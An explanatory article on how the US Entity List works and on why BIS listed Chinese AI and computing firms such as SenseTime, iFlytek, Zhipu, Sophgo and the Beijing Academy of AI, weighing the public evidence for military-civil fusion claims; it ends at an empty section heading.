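# US Entity List designations of Chinese AI companies and their military rationales

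## How the Entity List works and what military-civil fusion means

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutes, agencies and individuals. Exporters need a licence for some or all of the US-controlled goods, software and technology they send to a listed party. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on commercial and dual-use exports. Since October 2019 BIS has added many of China's best-known AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. US officials have often justified measures against Chinese technology companies by citing military-civil fusion, China's state policy of sharing technology, people and resources between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But the law behind the Entity List does not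 mention military-civil fusion, and BIS can list a company without alleging any tie to the PLA.

### From proposal to notice

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, and any member agency can propose a name. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President. Companies are therefore harder to remove than to add, since a single agency can block a removal, though the others can appeal.

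Section 744.11(b) of the regulations, printed in BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, sets the legal test. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is well short of proof, and a company can be listed before it has acted against those interests. The risk can also come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as its government preventing US officials from checking where exported goods ended up.

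A company can be listed on either national security or foreign policy grounds, and neither requires a military link. The regulation gives five examples of conduct that could qualify: supporting terrorists, strengthening the armed forces of states that sponsor terrorism, making or supplying conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, obstructing an end-use check, and risking a violation of the export rules. Only the weapons example comes close to what people usually mean by helping the PLA. The committee can also act on conduct outside these examples.

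BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed 20 police bodies and eight companies on foreign policy grounds alone, over repression in Xinjiang. The courts have since accepted human rights as a lawful ground for listing. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) listed 16 entities, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo and related firms, on both national security and foreign policy grounds. BIS cited their part in developing advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, their sales to Chinese public security bodies, and the risk that exported items could be diverted to Huawei, which was already on the list.

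Both notices appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and both give very short explanations. In 2019, BIS stated its factual accusation against all 28 entities in one sentence. The Sophgo explanation is a few lines long and does not separate what each of the 16 entities did. BIS identified no contract, shipment or document in either case. The committee must have specific facts but need not publish them, so readers see the stated grounds without the supporting evidence.

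The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts them from the usual requirement to propose a rule and invite public comment, so a listing can take effect the day BIS publishes it.

### What a listed company can do about it

The same section of the statute bars companies from challenging Entity List decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets them ask a judge whether an agency had enough evidence and explained itself properly. Apart from constitutional claims, they can argue only that the agency acted *ultra vires*, that is, beyond its legal powers.

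The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) showed how little this offers. Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, was listed in 2020 over forced labour. It denied the charge and sought a preliminary injunction, arguing among other things that BIS had shown no "specific and articulable facts". The court refused to examine the point. To win, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Neither a factual mistake nor a thin explanation meets that standard. The judges likened claims under it to a "Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. They also doubted that a breach of the agency's own regulations could ever count, which is a problem for listed companies because the evidence test is in the regulations, not the statute.

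A listed company's remaining option is to petition the agencies that made the decision. The rule that widened the grounds for listing also established the right to request removal (BIS, 2008). The company sends its reasons and supporting material to the committee's chair, and the members vote on the usual timetable. Removal requires a unanimous vote. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or one that no longer poses a significant risk. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but it need not give reasons, so a company may have to rebut evidence it has never seen. The company also cannot use the administrative appeal that the export regulations provide for other decisions. Apart from petitions, the committee is supposed to review the list regularly on its own initiative.

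Moloney (2025), in a law review comment defending BIS's authority, concedes that listings often lack transparency, involve long delays and face limited court review. There is a case for secrecy, since publishing facts about a procurement network could expose the intelligence sources behind them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence for a listing is.

### One computer, one buyer

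A US seller can normally ship an ordinary office computer to a commercial buyer in China without a licence. The regulations cover the computer, as they cover nearly everything in the United States. It is also on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS controls by type, but in one of the least restricted categories, controlled mainly for anti-terrorism reasons.

If the buyer is SenseTime, the seller finds the company on the Entity List. Its entry in the October 2019 notice requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR". BIS explains in its guidance that this phrase covers everything on the Commerce Control List and also EAR99 goods, which are subject to the regulations but not named on that list. The office computer therefore needs a licence, as would an ordinary desk. According to BIS, the requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate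 consignee such as a forwarding agent, the ultimate consignee or the end user. Selling through an unlisted dealer therefore does not avoid the requirement if SenseTime is the end user. The 2019 notice also rules out licence exceptions, which let some exports go ahead without an application.

The seller can still apply for a licence. For the companies listed in October 2019, BIS promised case-by-case review of a few categories, including certain protective gear against chemical and biological agents. A computer falls outside those categories and faces a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome a starting assumption against the sale. This is the most common review policy across the list. Some entries require a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, or only for some of those items, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025).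 If an entry covered that whole list, the computer would still need a licence but the desk would not. For some other companies the requirement is broader and includes chips made outside the United States, under a rule that became important after 2020.

A listing restricts only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items subject to the regulations. BIS confirms that Americans may still buy from a listed company, although they should make sure that any US-origin goods reached the company lawfully. Other dealings are also permitted, but BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" and advises caution. Any restriction on owning a listed company's shares would come from a separate Treasury list.

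### What military-civil fusion means in China

The Chinese term for military-civil fusion is *junmin ronghe*. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai traced its history in *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the early 1980s, Deng Xiaoping's government was already looking for ways to make economic development and military modernization support each other, under the older name of civil-military integration. Xi Jinping made the idea a national strategy. In his report to the Communist Party congress of October 2017, he said that making the country prosperous and making the military strong should "go hand in hand", and called for "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The same congress added "the strategy of military-civil fusion development" to the party's constitution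 as one of seven strategies, which also include rural revitalization and sustainable development.

These texts set the goal of sharing talent, resources and inventions between the defence industry and the commercial economy. They do not specify which companies must take part or how, and American readers have answered those questions in two quite different ways.

One reading of military-civil fusion is that it lets the PLA draw on any Chinese company. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, said in January 2020 that Chinese law obliged companies and researchers to share technology with the military. The Department of Defense said more cautiously in early 2024 that the strategy helps the PLA acquire technology and expertise from companies, universities and research programmes that appear to be civilian. If that is right, a company's commercial business offers little reassurance that its technology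 won't reach the PLA.

Kania and Laskai argue instead that "fusion" is mostly an aspiration, carried out unevenly. They found no statute that compels companies to take part. The party constitution binds only party members, and a draft law on military-civil fusion had made little progress by 2020. China's security laws impose broad duties to assist the state, but they are too vague to support a procurement system. State-owned arms makers still dominated military contracts, and the licensing rules shut out companies with foreign investors. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mostly in auxiliary roles. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (*Asia Policy*, 2021) likewise treats the policy's record as a possible sign that China struggles to bring market forces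 into its state sector.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state could force a company to hand over a technology, with or without a law. They argue that this seldom happens, because nobody can build a complex weapon by coercing thousands of suppliers one at a time. The dispute is over whether the power to compel should count against a company that has not visibly been compelled.

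The 2 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because it is old and describes a whole sector, while the Entity List deals with particular firms, often the most capable ones. The CNAS study itself cites reports that a laboratory run jointly by Baidu and the state defence electronics group CETC worked on AI for military command and control. Later assessments tend to take the policy more seriously. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. The think tank FDD (2026) sees a growing commitment, and notes that the robot maker Unitree acknowledged funding from sources connected to the Chinese military in a stock exchange filing. The filing is good evidence about Unitree, but it does not show that every robotics company is in the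 same position.

The choice of reading affects how the listing test applies. If China can put any of its technology companies to military use at will, nearly all of them arguably pose a "significant risk" of future involvement, and the committee hardly needs facts about the individual firm. It does need those facts if participation is patchy.

### The list on which fusion is a legal criterion

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act, which gives military-civil fusion a statutory definition. A company operating in the United States can qualify if it is owned by or affiliated with the PLA or certain other state bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated section 1260H Chinese military companies list* (2025) lists the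 ways to meet the contributor definition after Congress widened it in December 2024. They include knowingly receiving state help through programmes linked to military-industrial planning, affiliation with the industry ministry, location in a military-civil fusion zone, and holding a military production licence.

Some of these criteria have little to do with arms work. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon called Baidu a contributor because of its affiliation with the industry ministry and did not mention command and control. It called the facial-recognition company CloudWalk a contributor because the state had named it a "Little Giant", a label for promising specialised firms.

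Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that being on the Pentagon's list restricts defence contracting but does not in itself bar exports to the company. Companies on this list also have better protection in court than those on the Entity List. Since the 2024 amendment, the Pentagon must publish a justification for each one, and judges review the evidence in the ordinary way.

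The drone maker DJI tested this in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided in August. The court accepted that DJI was receiving state assistance, relying largely on a news article about the benefits of DJI's government technology-centre status. It would not uphold the further finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation except the heading. The case went back to the lower court, which may read the classified version, whereas Changji could not get any court to look at the evidence.

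The Entity List has no such definition and BIS publishes little of its reasoning, so each listing from 2019 onward raises three questions. The first is whether BIS named military-civil fusion in the notice or whether officials and commentators supplied that explanation afterwards. The second is whether BIS alleged a military customer or a military use, since "military modernization", a phrase common in later notices, does not necessarily mean that a company sells to the PLA. The third is whether there is evidence that people outside the government can check, such as a contract, a procurement record or a company filing.

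## October 2019: AI companies listed over surveillance in Xinjiang

On 9 October 2019, BIS added the first large group of Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, over their alleged part in police surveillance. It listed 28 entities in all. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where the US government accuses Chinese authorities of mass detention of Uighurs and other Muslims. The other eight were companies. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu make facial-recognition software, and iFlytek specialises in speech recognition. Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, Meiya Pico sells digital forensics tools, and Yixin is a little-known firm with an office in Urumqi, the regional capital.

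### The stated ground

BIS found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" such activities. It accused all 28 entities of involvement in human rights abuses in China's campaign of repression, arbitrary mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

BIS cited only foreign policy in its findings about the 28 entities. The phrase "national security" appears in the notice only where BIS recites the general rules for listing, and BIS did not mention the PLA, military modernization or military-civil fusion. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Defense Department sits on the committee that made the decision and BIS has cited military reasons for other listings, such as that of Zhipu, a developer of language models, in January 2025.

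In the notice, BIS gave addresses in Xinjiang for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin. For the four AI companies it gave only addresses in Beijing (SenseTime and Megvii), Hefei (iFlytek) and Shanghai (Yitu), so the notice contains nothing specific to connect them with the region. This does not rule out their involvement there, since software sold from Beijing can run in a Xinjiang police station.

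BIS applied the same licence policy to the companies as to the police, with a presumption of denial for nearly all items. The policy treats a processor for a police project the same as one for a phone app. The few items that BIS said it would review case by case are mostly equipment for detecting explosives and chemical, biological or radiological hazards, along with some protective and medical goods. BIS said that reviewing exports in advance would help it keep US items out of activities contrary to US foreign policy.

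Some observers suspected a link between the listings and trade talks because Chinese negotiators were in Washington that week, but Commerce officials denied any connection. According to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), the two may have been connected, but many people had expected listings over Xinjiang since BIS listed Huawei in May. Even if trade politics influenced the timing, it would not explain why these companies were chosen.

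### Public evidence on the four AI companies

The clearest evidence concerned iFlytek, which in 2016 won a bid to supply police in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, with 25 sets of equipment for collecting voice patterns, according to procurement documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *China’s leading AI start-ups hit by U.S. blacklisting* (2019). The purchase was part of a government programme that also collected residents' DNA, fingerprints and three-dimensional portraits. Before the listing, Rutgers had cut its ties with iFlytek, and in June 2019 MIT reportedly began to reassess its own partnership because of the company's technology in Xinjiang, as TechNode's *China closes ranks as AI firms join Huawei on US blacklist* (2019) recounts.

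In its reported replies, iFlytek discussed its business but not Kashgar. It said that it had planned for a listing and that its daily operations would not suffer much. It added that the United States had provided only 0.01 percent of its income the year before, according to Yicai Global's *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban*. That figure is largely irrelevant because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy from the United States, not what it sells there. The Los Angeles Times noted that all the listed companies probably trained their algorithms on computers with Intel and Nvidia chips.

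SenseTime had owned a majority stake in a police surveillance company in Xinjiang but sold it shortly before the listing, after an international outcry. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019), the company said it was "deeply disappointed", that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and that it was developing a code of ethics for AI. It also said that it had no business in Xinjiang and knew of no use of its technology there. The claim to have no business there may well have been true after the sale. But the legal test also covers past involvement, and a recent owner of a police contractor in the region almost certainly knew how the police there used such technology.

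The public case against Megvii had weakened before the listing. In June 2019 Human Rights Watch withdrew an allegation that a phone app used to track Uighurs contained Megvii's technology. The company, which was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, thought the matter was settled. It told Fortune (2019) that there were "no grounds" for the listing. It said projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. These figures show that Xinjiang mattered little to Megvii's finances, but they also confirm that the company had worked there in 2018. They don't show whether its customers there were police or businesses.

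The press had least to report about Yitu. In April 2019 the New York Times named it, Megvii and SenseTime as sources of software used to profile and track Uighurs, according to ABS-CBN's *China's blacklisted AI firms*. Yitu protested against the listing but offered little rebuttal, saying it would "remain in communication with the U.S. government", according to Caixin's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019). China's foreign ministry called the American allegations "nonsense" and an excuse to interfere in domestic politics.

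BIS may have had much better evidence than the newspapers, but it published none. It gave the same explanation for listing Yitu as for listing iFlytek, although outsiders could point to a specific police contract only for iFlytek.

### Human rights as a legal ground

Commerce had stated since 2012 that human rights abuses could justify a listing, but it first acted on that position in October 2019, as the D.C. Circuit noted in its *Changji Esquel* decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) thought these listings were the first use of the list against companies accused of abuses that did not otherwise involve US-controlled items.

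Changji, the spinning mill that BIS listed over forced labour in 2020, brought a legal challenge to this new use of the Entity List. It based its argument on the 2018 export control statute, which requires Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten the United States and refers to one paragraph of policy aims for this purpose. That paragraph covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph. If Changji was right, Commerce could not list a company for human rights abuses alone, and it would have needed a security reason to list SenseTime and the others as well.

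The judges rejected this argument in July 2022. They relied on another clause, which lets Commerce take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute unless the law prohibits it. They held that listing human rights abusers "falls comfortably within" this power because the statute's aims include protecting human rights. Changji's lawyers had weakened their case by conceding at the hearing that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers.

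The court's ruling gives the 2019 listings solid but limited support. The court asked only whether Commerce had broken a clear prohibition, and it deferred to the government on foreign affairs. A court free to choose the best reading of the statute might have found the question harder.

In March 2023, BIS amended section 744.11(b) of its regulations to include "the protection of human rights throughout the world" as a US foreign policy interest (Federal Register, 2023). BIS said the change confirmed a longstanding position, and cited two of its rules, from 2012 and 2014. Those rules, however, referred to "export control violations involving abuse of human rights", which sounds narrower than the grounds BIS used in 2019, when it did not accuse the companies of violating export controls. The new wording was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition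 of federal regulations.

In June 2020, BIS listed more surveillance companies over their activities in Xinjiang, including the facial-recognition firm CloudWalk. In March 2023 it added five more Chinese firms on the same grounds. One was in the same Urumqi office tower that BIS gave as an address for Hikvision in 2019.

### Evidence of work for the PLA

Nothing described so far involves China's armed forces. The most detailed public evidence on military involvement appeared six years after the listing and concerns a former subsidiary of iFlytek.

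In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched procurement notices for Chinese keywords and used a language model to check each candidate against their definition of "AI-related", which is broad and includes drones, virtual reality and data processing as well as machine learning. A person decided the cases where the keyword search and the model gave different results.

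The study found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned arms makers and defence-linked research institutions still dominated the top of the table, but 243 of the 338 were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. These won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, against roughly $747,000 for state-owned enterprises.

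iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. One was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System" and another was for a system to support decision-making. McFaul and colleagues call the company an important military supplier.

iFlytek Digital is not the company that BIS listed, though. It was an iFlytek subsidiary until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The study's authors found that the new owners were ultimately iFlytek executives, and they take this as a sign of continuing links. That seems reasonable, and a sale to one's own executives is not much of a separation. Still, the contracts date from 2023 and 2024 and belong to a company that had formally left the group. They show that people at the top of iFlytek had an interest in a business that served the PLA. They cannot show why the committee voted as it did in 2019.

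The study's discussion of individual suppliers does not mention SenseTime, Megvii or Yitu. This is weak evidence that they avoided military work, because the dataset contains no classified contracts, covers only a small fraction of the PLA's published ones, and lacks some notices from early 2023. The study also did not examine organisations with a single award.

These numbers make it harder to dismiss private participation in military-civil fusion as negligible, even though an older estimate put the share of private high-tech firms doing defence work at 2 percent. The two figures measure different things, so a few hundred private suppliers can make up most of a list of PLA vendors and still be a tiny share of China's technology companies. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy brought these suppliers in.

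### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon has separately assessed three of the four companies under Section 1260H, which makes contributing to military-civil fusion a legal criterion for listing. It added Megvii and Yitu to its list in early 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). In January 2025 it removed Megvii, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list of Chinese military*, and added SenseTime and CloudWalk. TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime, and CloudWalk to military list* (2025) reports that companies added that month disputed the label. SenseTime was still on the list in June 2026, according to GovConExec, and a summary by BestHub also names Yitu.

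These designations do not settle whether the companies work for the PLA, because a company can meet the definition through state support or affiliations without selling anything to the armed forces. The Pentagon's choices are also hard to reconcile with the procurement evidence. It added SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu in 2024 and 2025, while iFlytek had the best-documented connection to a PLA supplier. Megvii's removal after one year shows that a designation can be lifted quickly, but it does not affect Megvii's place on the Entity List, which different officials decide separately.

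Congress created the Section 1260H list in a 2021 defence act, so none of this could have been a reason for listing the companies in 2019.

### Whether police work counts as military-civil fusion

Some people in Washington would say the distinction between police and army matters little. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) proposed more companies for the Pentagon's list, describing them as military-civil fusion contributors central to the PLA's modernization and to "internal-security operations". If helping with internal security is enough to qualify, a company that supplies the Xinjiang police is part of military-civil fusion.

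The export regulations give this view some support. A separate section, 744.21, restricts certain exports to "military end users" in China, a term that includes the national police, according to the eCFR. But a company that sells to a military end user counts as one itself only if its own functions support "military end uses", which the section defines in terms of weapons and other military items. Voice recorders for the Kashgar police don't obviously qualify. BIS also did not rely on this section in 2019.

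Police surveillance technology also has military uses. The PLA has published requests for systems that recognise faces and gaits, which CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* links partly to guarding military sites. A company that can build face recognition for the police could presumably build it for a naval base. This is a reason to worry that SenseTime or Yitu might sell such systems to the PLA in future, but it is not evidence that either has done so.

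Calling all of this military-civil fusion makes the term too broad. The Chinese policy is about sharing between the civilian economy and the armed forces, while police forces in many countries buy technology from private companies. If the term covered every police supplier, readers could learn very little from it about a company's role in building up the PLA.

The 20 police bodies listed in the 2019 notice included the police bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs farms, businesses and whole towns in the region. A supplier to that bureau would have had a customer that was at least partly military. But BIS treated the bureau as part of the regional police, accused it of the same abuses as the others, and did not connect any of the eight companies to it.

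## 2020 to September 2025: military modernization becomes a stated reason

In December 2020, BIS cited military-civil fusion by name when it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the Entity List. SMIC makes chips mostly to other firms' designs and is not an AI company, but its listing shows that BIS can name the policy in a notice when it wants to. In the notices on AI companies discussed below, BIS referred to "military modernization" instead, and it alleged much more about some companies than about others.

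### SMIC in December 2020

BIS said in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) that it was listing SMIC "as a result of China's military-civil fusion (MCF) doctrine" and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military-industrial complex. It did not identify the entities or describe the dealings.

The licence policy for SMIC was milder than the one for the AI companies listed in 2019. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, which were then among the most advanced, and said it would review other applications case by case. A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC could not yet make such chips and called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The government was therefore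 acting partly on what SMIC might make later, which the "significant risk" part of the legal test allows.

In its notice, BIS said the 10-nanometre limit was meant to stop the technology from supporting China's "military modernization efforts". Its public statement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), has nearly the same sentence but ends with "military-civil fusion efforts". BIS seems to have treated the two phrases as interchangeable, so if a later notice doesn't mention "military-civil fusion", that is only weak evidence that the policy played no part.

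BIS was more specific about other organisations in the same notice. It listed 25 shipbuilding research institutes for acquiring or trying to acquire US items for PLA programmes. It accused Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications of directly helping to develop and produce advanced weapons. BIS also listed the drone maker DJI that day, but on human rights grounds, with no military allegation.

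### 4Paradigm and Inspur in March 2023

In March 2023, BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added 4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses, along with the server maker Inspur Group, the processor designer Loongson and three research institutions. BIS accused all six of "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" to support China's "military modernization."

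The accusation concerns purchases, but BIS did not say what 4Paradigm had bought or which part of the armed forces would benefit. It gave more detail about Suzhou Centec, a communications company in the same notice. BIS said Centec had sought US items for PLA programmes, supplied companies already on the Entity List, hosted military-civil fusion exhibitions and advertised military uses for its products. An outsider could look for evidence of the exhibitions and advertisements, but BIS gave no such lead for 4Paradigm.

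The six also received a "footnote 4" designation, named after a numbered note in the Entity List. An ordinary listing restricts items subject to the EAR, which don't include many goods made outside the United States. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, footnote 4 extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology, software or equipment when a company with the designation is a party to the deal. Zou (2023), in *The U.S. Adds 28 Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist*, calls this the "long arm" of US jurisdiction.

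Footnote 4 can cut a company off from foreign suppliers as well as American ones, because most advanced chip factories rely on American machines. If a factory in Taiwan uses such machines to make an advanced chip for 4Paradigm, the sale will probably need a US licence, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

### Zhipu in January 2025

Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and develops the GLM family of language models. BIS listed it and nine subsidiaries on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, the company was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the Entity List. It had been the first Chinese company to publicly sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

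The notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains the listing of all ten entities in one sentence. BIS said they advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no PLA customer, contract or military system. It also did not accuse Zhipu of acquiring US goods, an accusation it had made against 4Paradigm. BIS objected to the research itself and its "integration", which may mean building AI into military systems, though BIS did not explain the word. The agency's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), repeats the reason and adds no evidence.

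BIS gave a fuller explanation for listing the only other company in that notice, a Beijing laser firm. It said the firm was helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, for advanced chip factories, and that this would let China make advanced chips for military use. A reader may doubt parts of this reasoning but can follow it. For Zhipu, BIS did not explain how the research would benefit the military.

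Geopolitechs also reported, incorrectly, that Zhipu had received footnote 4. Zhipu's entries in the notice lack both the label and the accompanying reference to the foreign-product rule, so its listing does not cover the additional foreign-made goods that 4Paradigm's does. This matters less for the most powerful AI chips, because the United States has restricted their sale to all buyers in China since October 2022.

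Zhipu said on the night of the announcement that it strongly opposed the decision, which it said "lacks factual basis." The rest of its statement, which Geopolitechs reproduces in full, describes the company's models and commercial success. Zhipu did not say whether it had military customers, and BIS had given little detail about its accusation.

Zhipu disclosed more about its customers when it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its draft prospectus, published on the exchange's disclosure site, HKEXnews, lists more than 8,000 institutional customers as of June 2025, including private companies and "public sector entities". This confirms that Zhipu works for the Chinese state, but the example it gives of that work, a system that monitors city bus traffic, is civilian. About 85 percent of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from models installed on customers' own computers, which makes it hard for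 outsiders to see how customers use them.

In the same document, Zhipu said the listing had not materially harmed it because it "did not rely on any EAR item" between 2022 and mid-2025. The claim is surprising for a company that spent seven times its revenue on research and development in 2024, but it may be literally true, since Zhipu's suppliers include firms that sell computing as a service, and a company that rents computing does not have to import the chips itself. Zhipu's directors also assumed that the US government would not tighten the rules further.

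After Zhipu's shares began trading in January 2026, Liu and Osawa reported in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that demand and US export controls were making computing power a growing constraint, and that the company was considering designing its own chip, citing three people with direct knowledge of the plan. The constraint may come mainly from the country-wide chip controls, so the report does not show that Zhipu's Entity List designation caused the shortage.

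The PLA's procurement notices are the best place to look for evidence of military use. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests by PLA units for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek "and others". It mentions Zhipu only as a reported user of Huawei's chips. Zhipu's models could be among the "others", and the PLA could download many of them without a contract because Zhipu releases them openly. But the evidence on Zhipu is much weaker than the evidence on iFlytek's former subsidiary, which won 20 identifiable PLA contracts.

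### Sophgo and the chip inside a Huawei processor

BIS listed Sophgo and 15 related entities on the same day as Zhipu, but in a separate notice and on broader grounds. It cited chips that furthered surveillance and weapons programmes, including programmes for weapons of mass destruction, as well as police customers and the possible diversion of chips to Huawei. Two of the 16 entities were in Singapore.

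Strong public evidence supports the concern about Huawei. In 2024, a chip found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. That November, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips.

Sophgo, an affiliate of the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, had said in October that it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". The match is compatible with that denial, because it shows that a chip of Sophgo's design, or an identical one, ended up in a Huawei product, but not who passed it on. The match is probably still enough to support an allegation of a *risk* of diversion, because BIS did not need to show intent on Sophgo's part.

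Footnote 4 mattered because Sophgo's supplier, TSMC, was in Taiwan, and an ordinary listing might not have restricted it. BIS gave all 16 entities a footnote 4 designation, so TSMC would need a US licence to make chips for them with American tools, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

BIS's other allegations lack this kind of support. BIS did not name a weapon that contained a Sophgo chip or a police force that had bought one. Finding a chip in a Huawei AI processor does not show that the chip, or the processor, went into a weapon.

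Officials went further in the press release than in the notice. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS described the 16 entities as "acting at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips. This alleges state direction, but domestic chipmaking is an industrial goal as well as a military one. In the same release, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, cited the security concerns raised by China's "military-civil fusion", a term absent from the notice. His remark also covered that day's wider chip rules, so it is not a finding about Sophgo.

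### The March 2025 listings

The Trump administration continued this policy. In late March 2025, BIS added about 80 entities from several countries, including 12 in AI and advanced computing. The best known was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that publishes large AI models.

BIS accused the Academy and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom of acquiring or trying to acquire US items in support of military modernization. It also said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". This allegation is stronger than the one against Zhipu because it concerns the purpose of the work, not just its possible benefit. But BIS did not identify a model, a chip or a military user, or say which organisation had done what. Its press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*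 (2025), described the customers of all 12 entities more loosely, as end-users with "close ties to the country's military-industrial complex".

The Academy said it was "shocked" that a private non-profit institution had been listed and asked Washington to withdraw a decision "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. As evidence of its openness, it cited about 200 released models, nearly 100 datasets and more than 600 million model downloads, according to Cheng (2025), *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, in the state newspaper China Daily. These figures are at best a partial answer, because a laboratory that publishes most of its work can still do some for the armed forces, which can also use published models.

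BIS gave more detailed reasons for listing six Inspur subsidiaries, five in mainland China and Hong Kong and one in Taiwan. It said they had contributed to supercomputers for military end use, particularly by seeking US items for projects of the "Chinese government and/or military". That wording doesn't specify how many of the projects were military. BIS applied a policy of denial to the six, which is stricter than the presumption of denial it applied to the Academy.

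The 2023 listing named only the parent, Inspur Group. Intel and IBM resumed business with its subsidiaries soon afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. One of the units listed in 2025 had moved its registered address about two kilometres from the parent's, possibly to get around the restrictions. The 2025 listing therefore seems at least partly intended to close a gap left by the 2023 listing.

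The remaining four entities had ties to Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers. BIS said they had supplied Sugon with manufacturing capacity and helped to develop exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Their link to the armed forces was through Sugon, which BIS had listed in June 2019 for building supercomputers used by military end users. All 12 entities received footnote 4.

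### From advanced research to military benefit

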